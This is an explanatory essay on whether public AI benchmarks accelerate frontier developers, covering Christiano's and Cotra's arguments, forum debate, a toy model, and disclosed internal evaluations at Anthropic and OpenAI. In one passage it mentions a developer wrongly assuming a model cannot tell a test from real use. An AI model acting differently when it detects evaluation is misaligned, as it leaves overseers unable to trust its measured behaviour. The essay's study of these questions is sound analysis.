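# Do public AI benchmarks change what developers build, given their private evaluations?

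## What is the dispute about public benchmarks and private tests?

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so researchers can give several models the same tasks and compare their scores. Universities, non-profit organisations and companies publish benchmarks for mathematics, programming, biology and many other abilities, and developers quote the results when they release a model. The Markup's *Everyone is judging AI by these tests* (2024) reports that no official standard exists, so a few benchmarks have become standard by custom, and companies use them to impress investors, customers and other researchers.

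Some people who worry about the pace of AI think that publishing a benchmark adds to the danger. Suppose a university group publishes 500 tasks in which a model must design and run a machine-learning experiment, and the best current models fail nearly all of them. The dispute is about whether publishing the tasks leads OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to develop this ability sooner. People who worry about this say it does, because the companies now have a target and a way to measure how far they are from it. The usual reply is that these companies already have their own tests, as well as many users and a great deal of revenue to guide them, so one more public test changes little.

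People on both sides tend to conflate the claims that companies use a benchmark, that it redirects their effort, and that it makes models gain an ability earlier than they otherwise would have. A company might print its score on the 500 tasks in a launch announcement, but it can compute that score after it has finished the model, so use is weak evidence of redirected effort. If the company moves ten researchers onto experiment design because of the benchmark, the benchmark has redirected effort. But those researchers may raise the score without much improving the models' ability to run experiments, or may deliver an ability that was about to arrive anyway.

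The dispute is about the counterfactual effect of a public benchmark, which is the difference between what happens with the benchmark and what would have happened without it. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the latter. One forum commenter tried to estimate an effect of this kind for a case from 2023. A team called ARC Evals had tested whether GPT-4 could act as an agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser, and OpenAI described the work in the model's documentation. The commenter thought this description may have inspired the makers of AutoGPT, a popular early agent program. But other people were already building similar software, so the commenter guessed that the description made a difference of no more than a few weeks.

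### Public, hidden and internal tests

Here, a public benchmark is a published test with a stated task and scoring rule, on which anyone can compare models. A typical example is MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, whose questions and answers anyone can download. Developers train models on text from much of the internet, so the training data may include the questions. This is called contamination, and it can make a score reflect memory more than ability. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a small demonstration in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems and none of ten recent ones from Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

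A hidden-item benchmark is one answer to contamination. Its makers announce what type of task it contains but withhold the questions. The SAT, the American university entrance test, works this way. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards rank AI models on coding and mathematics with questions that the company does not release. The secrecy is imperfect because anyone who tests a commercial model has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them.

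An internal evaluation is a test that a developer builds or buys for its own use and need not disclose. A company might, for example, collect a thousand programming requests that its last model got wrong and run every new version on them overnight. Nobody outside the company would know the questions, the results, or even that the test existed. A Google spokesperson told The Markup that the company uses both "academic benchmarks and internal benchmarks" to measure its models' progress, which leaves open which kind guides its decisions when the two disagree. Companies with many users can also run A/B tests, where they give some users a new model and others the old one, then compare how the two groups behave.

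The sources use "private" and "internal" inconsistently. Truong and colleagues write "private benchmarks" for tests with hidden questions, while other writers use "private" for anything a company runs out of public view. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses "internal evaluations" for benchmark runs by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress and does not compete with the developers it measures.

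The difference between an internal evaluation and a hidden-item benchmark matters for the argument about acceleration. If a developer has a good internal evaluation of some ability, a public test of the same ability may be redundant for it. A hidden-item benchmark doesn't support that reply, because it is itself one of the tests whose effect is in dispute. Every developer can learn from it which ability somebody considers important and how far each model falls short. Truong and colleagues separate a benchmark's content (the questions, the answer key, and the rules for marking and for adding up the marks) from its design (the ability the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does measure it). They recommend hiding the content and publishing the design, which makes sense as a defence against cheating. But someone who fears acceleration may worry about the design at least as much,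 since developers can use it to decide which ability to work on.

The simplest way for a developer to optimize for a test is hill-climbing, which means changing the model or its training, running the test again, keeping the change if the score went up, and repeating. A test that takes an hour and returns a number suits this well, whoever wrote it. Developers can also train models directly on tasks. An RL environment is a task with an automatic grader, used for reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The same programming problem, with a script that checks the solution, can be a benchmark item at one organization and an RL environment at another.

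Truong and colleagues credit public benchmarks with rapid progress. They mention that models saturated GLUE, an early set of language tasks, within a year of its launch, meaning that the best models scored so near the top that the benchmark no longer separated them. This shows that scores on a public test can climb fast, but it doesn't show how fast the same models would have improved if nobody had published GLUE.

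### Christiano's argument for sharing

Paul Christiano made the fullest early defence of publishing. He founded the Alignment Research Center, whose ARC Evals team later became METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The team had to decide how much to reveal about what language models could do, and some people concerned about AI risk thought it should reveal very little. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued that sharing such information reduces the risk from powerful AI even though it may increase investment in AI. He meant tasks and evaluation frameworks, test results, descriptions of models' strengths and weaknesses, and some details of how to build agents, so his argument covers more than public benchmarks.

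Christiano accepted that sharing information about what models can do speeds up progress. People who underestimate the models may invest more once someone corrects them, and researchers may find it easier to improve models if they know what the models cannot do. But he also saw harm in underestimating AI. A company that misjudges its own model may spend too little on security, or wrongly assume that the model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments react to evidence of dangerous abilities, and they will react late if the evidence is poor. Christiano thought that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk "by tens of percent". As a "wild guess", he put the benefits of sharing at five to ten times the harm from faster progress.

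Most of the essay explains why speeding up AI might do little harm. In its most unusual argument, Christiano supposed that some of the speed gained now comes back as slower progress later, because early investors use up the easy improvements. Write *r* for the days of slowdown later for each day of acceleration now, and *v* for the value of a later day of preparation relative to a day now. Then speeding AI up by one day has a net value of *rv* − 1. For work on language-model agents, Christiano guessed that *r* was about 0.5, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He guessed that *v* was about 2 and often much more, since researchers and governments get more done about a danger once they can see it. With *r* at 0.5 and *v* at 2, the net value is zero. If *v* stays at 2, the result ranges from a loss of one day when *r* is 0 to a gain of 0.8 days when *r* is 0.9.

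So the conclusion depends heavily on *r*, which varies with the kind of progress the information speeds up. Christiano noted that *r* must average zero across all kinds, because if all progress comes a day sooner, powerful AI also arrives a day sooner. He expected *r* to be above zero for software and well below zero for better and more plentiful computer chips. A benchmark that leads companies to write better agent software would then do less harm per day of acceleration than one that persuades investors to pay for new chip factories.

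His other three reasons are more conventional. The people most eager to build powerful AI were already short of chips, money and trained staff, so exciting a few more people would add little. Different people also tended to discover the same useful ideas independently. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, was discovered more than once within two months of GPT-3's release. Finally, recent progress had come mainly from larger models and more efficient training, neither of which required detailed knowledge of what models could and could not do. This last reason was fair in 2023 but is weaker now, because reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks has become a major part of training, and developers have to choose those tasks.

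One of Christiano's reasons anticipates the later dispute. He held that published information mostly informs outsiders, since people who work with language models every day have a much stronger sense of what the models can do. The people pushing progress fastest would therefore learn least from it. He based this on those researchers' intuition, not on any tests their employers run. He offered no measurements, and he said the post was meant to put the basic view on record, not to give a complete or convincing argument. The same summer, ARC Evals published an account of its work on GPT-4 and Claude that left out the transcripts and the details of the agents. Christiano thought the team should eventually share much more of both.

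### Cotra's survey

Ajeya Cotra faced the same question as a grantmaker. She oversaw grants for research on AI risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and in the late summer of 2023 she wanted to invite proposals for better measurements of what systems built on language models can do in the real world. She wrote in an email to the people she consulted, "I expect this work to shorten timelines to superhuman AI", but she thought two benefits outweighed that harm. Good measurements could convince people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and would let people tie precautions to specific abilities.

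Cotra worried about the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can take a step alone, the person most optimistic about it tends to take it, even if nearly everyone else thinks it harmful. To check whether she was that person, she wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI for several years. She tried to include academics, policy specialists, staff of AI companies and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI. Thirty (64%) replied.

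Cotra first asked for a gut reaction to the call for proposals. Sixteen of the thirty respondents liked the idea, and eleven said they were torn or that it was complicated. Her main question was whether the call would do more good than harm overall, leaving aside what else she might do with her time.

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
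| Negative | 0 |

Twenty-five of thirty is a large majority, and 25 of the thirty respondents also rated their own view of the subject as largely independent (4 or 5 out of 5). The survey worked as a check on the unilateralist's curse, but it is much weaker evidence about acceleration. Respondents judged benefits and harms together, so someone who expected a large speed-up and larger benefits would give the same answer as someone who expected no speed-up at all. They also judged a draft that covered more than benchmarks, which Cotra later split into two calls. She had picked the sample herself, and 17 of the people she asked did not answer.

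Cotra's published questions did not ask how much companies' internal evaluations reduce the effect of a public one, although some respondents, such as Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, were well placed to know. The four respondents who let her publish their written comments did not raise the matter either. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who answered "no idea", feared that tests would create a false sense of security. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but had a reservation about what the grants would fund. A $5 million training run on game environments seemed bad to him, while runs under about $1 million were probably fine. Jonathan Uesato was more confident about tests of dangerous abilities than about tests of general usefulness, because they have less to do with making models better overall. Daniel Kokotajlo was positive, but thought there was a 50% chance that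 Cotra had something better to do.

The call for benchmarks went ahead that November. On the page announcing it, Open Philanthropy said there was a "plausible argument" that such benchmarks could speed up dangerous AI, but it judged that the benefits outweighed this real risk. It also disclosed there that Cotra and Christiano are married, so their verdicts are not quite independent. By July 2024 the foundation had granted $25 million under the call, and in February 2025 it opened a new one.

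The foundation required applicants to propose tests of agents, preferably on tasks from real professions, with the hardest ones taking a human expert hours. It also wanted scores that would rise gradually as models improved, and it suggested partial credit for unfinished tasks. These properties are useful in an early warning, but a researcher using the test to improve a model step by step would want much the same ones, since partial credit shows which changes helped long before the model can finish a task.

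### The argument on the forums

The reply about internal tests became public in January 2025. Charlie Steiner asked on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk, whether someone who regarded capability benchmarks as safety work could explain the idea. He could see how a benchmark of machine-learning research would help a company building an AI to do such research, because it would show the company where to improve. He could not see whom else it would help, and asked whether legislators would use it.

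Several people answered that they might. A law that restricts AI above some level of ability has to define that level, and it can use a test result to do so. Others wanted benchmarks to persuade doubters in the technology industry, although one of them added that a test designed to convince doubters also convinces investors. Another commenter suggested that perhaps the large companies "already have all kinds of internal benchmarks" and need no outside help, while the public sees none of the results. On that view, a published test informs the public without giving the companies a significant advantage. The commenter cited no company's practice as evidence.

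The bluntest version came from an account named throwaway 2025, which said that capabilities are "not bottlenecked on benchmarks" and that adding more was extremely unlikely to make a significant difference to progress. The claim is that a lack of benchmarks isn't holding developers back, because they already know well enough where their models fall short. This may be true, but the comment gives no data, no example and no explanation of how developers know this. Because the author is anonymous, readers also can't tell whether the comment reflects experience inside a company.

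A commenter took the opposite view in a different thread, about errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions. The commenter wrote that "benchmarks are how people optimize for capabilities" and that working on them had been a core method of progress for at least ten years. This is also an assertion, though it has some basis in history, since machine-learning researchers have long competed on shared tests. That history shows that researchers used the tests, and perhaps that the tests redirected their effort, but it doesn't show what the same researchers would have achieved with their own tests.

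Another participant in that thread described four possible effects of publishing a set of physics questions. Training on the questions could make a model smarter in general, or it could teach the model only physics trivia. Researchers could use the test to find better methods by trial and error, which the commenter called "grad student descent". Or models could memorise the questions, which would spoil the test even for finding better methods. Only the general gain in ability and the better methods speed up AI in the sense that worries people, and the commenter did not say which effect was most common.

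Part of the disagreement is about which tests to worry about. One participant, who valued benchmarks for informing decision-makers, doubted that companies would try to raise their scores on tests of bioterrorism or cybercrime, but was much more worried about tests of automated AI research. In a discussion of a project that puts AI agents on public display, a sceptic thought it was good to learn how competent a system is but bad to give companies a measurement they could run repeatedly. For this person, the minimum safeguard was that companies never have direct access to the test.

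The debate had hardly changed by February 2026, when Guthmann (2026) posted *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. "EV" stands for expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Michael Dickens said the biggest objection by far was that benchmarks speed up AI development, because visible progress attracts investment and tests help companies learn how to build better systems. Nick Laing added that companies compete for first place on leaderboards. He thought the net effect was incredibly hard to determine and probably negative. Nobody in the exchange offered a measurement of any of these mechanisms, and Christiano had already named the first two in 2023. Organisations that build benchmarks have continued to defend them as a source of information. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) presents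 them as a way to find out how AI will affect the world.

In January 2025, a forum commenter raised a checkable question under *Numberwang* (eggsyntax and ncase, 2025), a small experiment that tested whether language models could discover hidden rules about lists of numbers. The commenter was unsure whether hard, meaningful benchmarks do more harm than good, and called it "a load-bearing question" whether the big companies already have internal benchmarks as good as the public ones. If they do, the public ones add little as measuring tools. But the commenter also suspected that results on two public tests, the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and the advanced problems of FrontierMath, had shown the whole industry that OpenAI was right to let models reason for longer before answering, and that other developers would now change their strategies. Even a good internal evaluation could not have had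 that effect on rivals who never saw its results.

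## When would a public benchmark make no difference?

People usually make the reply about internal tests in a sentence or two, which hides how much it assumes. Written out, it says that publishing a benchmark changes nothing about what a developer builds, or when, as long as four things are true:

1. The developer already has, or would soon have, a test of the same ability.
2. That test guides the developer's decisions as well as the public benchmark would.
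3. The developer wants the ability anyway.
4. Publication has no other effect, for example on rivals or investors.

This is the redundancy argument, and its conclusion follows if all four premises are true. A false premise would defeat the argument but wouldn't prove that the benchmark speeds anything up, because a developer with no test of its own might ignore the public one.

### Causes that make no difference

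Something can cause an event that would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a standard philosophical example in which two assassins, A and B, take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him. B sees A pull the trigger and holds back, but would have fired if A had not. A's shot clearly causes the death, but the dictator would have died without it.

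The example was a problem for the philosopher David Lewis, who started from the idea that a cause is "something that makes a difference". He solved it by tracing a chain of dependence. Once A's bullet is in the air, the death depends on it, because B has already given up, and the bullet depends on A. So A's shot is a cause, even though the death does not depend directly on A's decision to shoot.

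Something similar can happen with tests. Suppose engineers learn from a public benchmark that their model gives up too early on long debugging tasks, and they fix the problem. A colleague had nearly finished an internal debugging test but dropped it when the public one appeared. The engineers would truthfully say that the benchmark led to the fix, but without it they would have made the same fix a week later. An insider's account of which test led to which improvement therefore can't settle the counterfactual effect unless we also know what the developer would have used instead, and how soon. B was standing there with a loaded gun, but a developer's substitute test may be a week or a year away, or nobody may have thought of it.

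### How each premise could fail

Release announcements are little help in checking whether a developer has its own test of an ability. Baack and colleagues (2026) point out that companies select the benchmarks in these announcements for outside readers, and that the selection probably differs from the full set they run.

The developer may lack such a test because it is expensive to build. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports on a request to EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said his team would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to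 $2 million, not counting the work of building the test. A large developer could easily afford that, but most university groups could not. Even a developer with enough money won't build a test for an ability it has never thought of measuring.

Two tests that a company lists under "cybersecurity" may not measure the same ability. A test made up of known flaws, some of which the model has read about in training, is a poor substitute for one with unpublished flaws.

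A developer can also have an internal test without using it to guide development. The test may be too noisy to separate two versions of a model, or too slow to run often, or the people who plan the next training run may not trust it. But the premise requires only that the internal test be as useful as the public one.

A public score is more useful to some decision-makers than to others. *More than Marketing?* (2024) reports how people in research, product development and policy used benchmark results. In research, a better score was enough for a model to count as good. In product and policy work, people wanted substantial further evidence, and a bad score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to rule it in. A public benchmark probably has more influence on a research team comparing two training methods than on a product team deciding whether to launch. Large developers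 have both kinds of team, so a benchmark can influence one part of a company and not another.

Developers would want their models to program well even without a public benchmark, because customers pay for that ability. It is harder to tell whether they would want abilities with no obvious buyer. In a forum discussion of METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete, someone who appeared to work at a large developer said that the company had its own reasons to care about long tasks and AI research, and that METR's benchmark had nothing to do with it. This is direct testimony that a developer wanted these abilities anyway, but the commenter had an interest in the answer, and few people doubt that companies want these particular abilities.

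As worded, the premise is also stronger than the argument needs. Companies have little reason to want a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, and a public test won't give them a reason. In Charlie Steiner's LessWrong thread, one commenter thought the profit motive even helps the public here, since companies can use such a test to make their product safer. So the argument can hold even if the premise is false, as it depends on whether the benchmark makes a developer want an ability more than before.

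The last premise, that publication has no other effect, concerns effects outside the developer. Truong and colleagues mention the attention and investment that a company can gain by topping a leaderboard. In *How to game the METR plot*, the LessWrong author shash42 (2025) suspected from "many anecdotes" that METR's graph of task lengths had influenced significant investment. If so, the graph could have sped up developers that never ran METR's tasks.

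A METR employee, speaking personally, gave reasons to think this effect is small. If the work mainly increased investment in AI that improves itself, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better agents, business customers would be choosing models by task length, and companies would be putting 16-hour tasks on their roadmaps for a particular quarter. The employee evidently thought none of this was happening. These signs are useful to look for, but they would reveal only a very large effect. They wouldn't show, for example, whether an investor had seen the graph and put somewhat more money into an AI company.

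A benchmark might also make investors more cautious if it showed that expensive new models barely beat old ones. Guthmann listed investment as an uncertain effect of benchmarking because results can kill hype as well as build it.

Making a test can affect developers separately from publishing it. In *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the slides that introduced Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals, the presenter suggested that not releasing a benchmark can sometimes reduce the risk of acceleration. If the makers share the benchmark only with the funder, developers can't build toward it. But if they also lend it to a company to test its models, that company gains a private test.

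### Pace, direction and scores

A public benchmark can make a difference in three ways. It can lead models to gain an ability sooner, it can lead developers to move staff, computing power or training data towards what it measures, or it can raise scores while the ability stays about where it was.

These effects can occur in any combination. If ten researchers move from medical questions to experiment design, AI may become capable at experiment design three months sooner and at medical questions three months later. That clearly changes the direction of development and the pace of each ability, but it is hard to say that AI as a whole has sped up. Someone who worries specifically about automated AI research would still count it as harm.

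Most of the historical evidence is about the direction of research. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives the example of FERET, a facial recognition challenge that ran from 1993 to 1998. The American standards agency NIST spent more than $6.5 million on it to draw researchers to a technology the Department of Defense wanted. The sponsors, at least, thought researchers would do less of this work without a push. Benchmarks can also influence which methods people try. In the 1960s, chess led AI researchers to concentrate on programs that search many moves ahead, because such programs won games.

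More generally, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) states that benchmarks "steer" progress as well as measure it, and Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues write that benchmarks shape the direction of AI development. Eriksson and colleagues offer this as background to their review of about 110 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings, not as a finding from those studies. The older examples also come from research communities that had no large businesses to guide them. FERET shows what a sponsor hoped to achieve with academics and small firms in the 1990s, and a company with its own evaluation staff may respond differently.

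*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* contains the much stronger claim that deep learning in its current form would have been impossible without ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers compared image recognition programs. If that is right, ImageNet affected the pace of research as well as its direction. But researchers also used ImageNet as a very large training set, so its success doesn't show what effect a test alone would have had.

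It is difficult to tell from a graph of scores over time whether a benchmark has affected the pace of development. *Mapping global dynamics* explains that when scores stop rising, the technology may have stalled, researchers may have lost interest, or the scores may have reached the top of the scale. Rising scores are just as ambiguous. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, the companies could be training on the benchmark. They could also have built models that are good at the task.

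Truong and colleagues connect this to the theory of strategic classification, which studies how people change their behaviour to do well under a known scoring rule. The benchmark's makers choose the rule, and the developer then decides how to change its model, at some cost, either to game the rule or to really improve. Much of the theory favours some secrecy or randomness as a defence against gaming, but openness can have advantages if the people being assessed respond by improving. This is uncomfortable for anyone worried about acceleration, because an open benchmark that developers can do well on only by building better models is an excellent benchmark and also the kind most likely to affect the pace of AI development.

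*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to measure the effect on scores alone. It counts a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one leading developer has publicly reported a result on it, then tests whether models look more capable on these benchmarks than on the others. The two groups must share one benchmark, called an anchor, to put the estimates on the same scale. The analysis uses each of 20 benchmarks as the anchor in turn, which gives 40 estimates of each model's capability, 20 from each group.

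On average, models appeared only 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that developers report than on those they don't. That is about two months of progress at the usual rate, and not much more than the difference between two randomly chosen groups of benchmarks. So there is little sign here that developers inflate the scores they advertise. The gap may even overstate gaming, because developers can also choose to report the benchmarks on which their models happen to do well.

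The result is much weaker evidence about pace, however. Suppose a developer works hard on a public programming benchmark and its model becomes better at programming in general. The model will then also do better on programming tests that nobody reports, and the gap between the groups will stay small. One would therefore expect a small gap whether benchmarks had no influence or had a large influence that produced real ability. Reporting is also only a rough guide to optimization, because a company can train towards a test and never mention it.

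Scores on a particular test may still be fragile. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of METR's tasks take humans between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the best models of 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, and several kinds of training, such as practice on cybersecurity contests, could raise a model's result without the developer intending it. The piece gives no example of a developer whose results rose this way. A test that covers a small part of a field is also limited in how much it can speed up that field. A commenter in Steiner's thread recalled one benchmark maker saying roughly this in defence of their own work.

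### A simple model

The disagreement about pace is mostly about the size of the effect. Few people would insist that a public benchmark has no effect at all, and the reply about internal tests still holds if the effect is only a day or two. A small model helps show which facts the size depends on. The model is not from a published source, and all the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a developer is trying to improve some ability. Without a good test it improves its models at a rate *r*₀, and with one it improves them at a faster rate *r*₁. (These have nothing to do with Christiano's *r*.) If nobody publishes a benchmark, the developer works at the slow rate for *D* months, until it has its own test, and at the fast rate from then on. If somebody does publish one, it works at the fast rate from the start. The time saved follows in two lines:

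- Without the public benchmark, the developer reaches level *r*₀*D* after *D* months. With it, the developer reaches the same level after *r*₀*D*/*r*₁ months.
- From that level on it works at rate *r*₁ in both cases, so the time saved is *D* − *r*₀*D*/*r*₁ = *D*(1 − *r*₀/*r*₁).

For instance, suppose the developer gains three points a month without a good test and four with one, and its own test is four months away. Gaining 12 points takes four months without the public benchmark and three with it, so the benchmark saves one month. It never saves more than that, because after four months the developer would have had an equally good test anyway. If the ability would have taken only two months to reach without the benchmark, the saving is half a month.

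The developer saves this time only if it has no private equivalent of the benchmark (probability *p*) and then adopts the public one (probability *a*). The expected saving is therefore *p* × *a* × *D*(1 − *r*₀/*r*₁). The probability *a* must be the chance of adoption among developers without a private equivalent, because they have the most reason to adopt the public benchmark.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
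|---|---|---|
| Chance of no private equivalent (*p*) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Chance of adopting the public benchmark (*a*) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Months until it has its own test (*D*) | 4 | 12 |
| Slow rate divided by fast rate (*r*₀/*r*₁) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Expected saving in months | 0.05 | 3.84 |

The large developer saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.05 months, or about a day and a half, because it has a 5% chance of saving one month and otherwise saves nothing. The small developer has a 64% chance of saving six months, so it saves an average of 0.8 × 0.8 × 12 × (1 − 0.5) = 3.84 months.

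Someone who fears very powerful AI will care about a speed-up at the small developer mainly if it also speeds up the largest developers, which are at the frontier. The share of the speed-up that carries over is called pass-through here. If pass-through is 5% (another invented number), the small developer's 3.84-month speed-up brings frontier progress forward by 0.19 months, or about six days. On these numbers, the public benchmark still speeds up the frontier more through the small developer than through the large one.

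That ranking is easily overturned. If the chance that the large developer has no private equivalent rises from 0.1 to 0.5, with everything else unchanged, its expected saving becomes 0.25 months, which is more than 0.19. The two savings are equal when the chance is about 0.38 or, with the chance kept at 0.1, when pass-through is about 1.3%. So two people who agree on the rest of the model can still disagree about which developers to worry about if only one of them thinks that large developers have gaps in their internal tests.

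The first premise of the redundancy argument, that the developer has or will soon have its own test, amounts to claiming that *p* or *D* is small in the model. If the developer wouldn't otherwise have pursued the ability, *r*₀ is close to zero, and the public benchmark saves nearly all of *D*. The formula doesn't include effects on rivals and investors, so anyone who rejects the fourth premise has to add them separately.

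The second premise, which is built into the model, is that the developer's own test, once it exists, is as good as the public one. If the large developer already had its own test but improved its models only 90% as fast with it as with the public benchmark, work that takes 12 months with the internal test would take 10.8 months with the public one. With a 0.5 chance of adoption, the expected saving is 0.6 months, which is 12 times the figure in the table. Using a slightly worse test for a year can therefore delay a company more than waiting a short time for a good one. However, the company might notice the problem and improve its test after a month, in which case most of the saving would disappear.

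The model includes the months saved in developing the ability the benchmark measures, but not the months lost on whatever the staff would have worked on instead, so it can't show whether AI as a whole has sped up.

It also covers only one benchmark at a time. If 100 benchmarks each saved a large developer 0.05 months, the total would be five months, which is not negligible. But the savings probably don't add up this simply, since many benchmarks test nearly the same thing and a company has limited staff to work on them. A new benchmark may mostly take attention away from older ones. How developers divide their effort could also depend on what they know about the scoring. Truong and colleagues describe work by the economist Florian Ederer and others on people rewarded on several measures. If those people don't know how much each measure will count, they have to spread their effort.

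Finally, *p* and *D* in the model don't depend on whether anyone publishes benchmarks. In practice they might, because companies may copy their internal tests from public ones, as the request for a harder version of a popular benchmark suggests. If, without public benchmarks, the large developer would have needed 12 months instead of four to devise its own test, and had a 0.3 chance of lacking one instead of 0.1, its expected saving would be 0.45 months, nine times the original figure.

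## What do the largest developers measure in private?

A large developer gains little from a public benchmark if it already has, or can soon make, a test of the same ability that is about as useful. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed enough about their internal evaluations to check whether they meet these conditions for programming and AI research. People who worry about acceleration should especially care about these two abilities, because a model that is good at them can help build the next one.

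### How a test enters development

Developers test models before, during and after a large training run. To choose the training data, researchers might first train two small models, one with extra physics textbooks and the other with extra computer code, and keep the mixture whose model does better on the abilities they want. During the run, they test saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, to see whether an ability is still improving. When training ends, managers look at test results before they decide whether to release the model.

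According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge how the model performs, build infrastructure to test the improvement at scale, and put the winning ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. Since writing evaluations is a routine part of this work, OpenAI probably gets a new test fairly quickly for anything its researchers are already trying to improve.

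A test that works well at one stage of development may be useless at another. To choose between data mixtures, researchers need a test that takes little compute and is precise enough to detect small differences between small models. A test that informs a release decision can take weeks and rely on human judges. Most of what the two companies have disclosed concerns finished models or the daily work of their staff, so it reveals more about how they track progress than about how they choose training data.

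### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an internal test that the company runs with every release. Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. No person has to mark the result, because a clock measures the speed and a fixed set of checks confirms that the code still works. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

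Anthropic warns in a footnote that the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all got the same task. A test like this would also suit hill-climbing very well, but Anthropic mentions running it only when it releases a model.

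Anthropic made another test from records of its own research. It found 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude took a detour that turned out badly. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

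The humans were at a disadvantage here because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when they chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the human's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Still, outsiders such as university groups would struggle to build this kind of test, because they don't have records of thousands of hours of real research, dead ends included.

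In some of these sessions, the researcher was trying to explain a model's low benchmark score. Anthropic doesn't say whether the benchmarks were public. But its researchers evidently spend time investigating low scores, which is closer to changing what they work on than announcing a good score is.

The company also tracks how often its programming agent, Claude Code, succeeds at the work its staff give it. A Claude model again judges the sessions, and counts one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Staff don't give each new model the same tasks, so part of a change in the rate can come from differences in the tasks.

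Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index in September 2026 to estimate how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic used internal records, including Slack messages, to rate its work, and put 26% of it at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February.

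Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that developers have no standard method for such measurements. The index also has no fixed set of tasks, so Anthropic can't run it on two checkpoints to see which is better. The number could rise just because staff became more willing to delegate. The index can track a trend over months, but it can't replace a benchmark of AI research.

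### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI measures something similar to Anthropic's session success rate. An AI agent examines the tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents and classifies each attempt as a success or a failure, leaving out those with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long they would take a human. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but a human had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

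In September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The company means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most research tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*

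Brown's remark is an impression, and he works for the company that sells the model. But such impressions are probably a large part of how developers learn what their models can do. By mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. People who use a model this much will notice many of its weaknesses without any benchmark, as Christiano argued in 2023. They may be worse at noticing that a new version is 2% better than the old one, which is what a researcher comparing two training methods needs to know.

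The graders differ more than the word "measurement" suggests:

| Internal measurement | What it measures | Who or what grades it | Same tasks for every model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training-code task | Speed-up of a small training program | A clock and correctness checks | Yes |
| Anthropic's next-step test | Choice of the next step in stalled research | A Claude model that knows the outcome | Yes |
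| Anthropic's session success rate | Success at staff members' real tasks | A Claude model | No |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Share of research work that AI performs | Claude models, from work records | No |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Success at researchers' real tasks | An AI agent | No |

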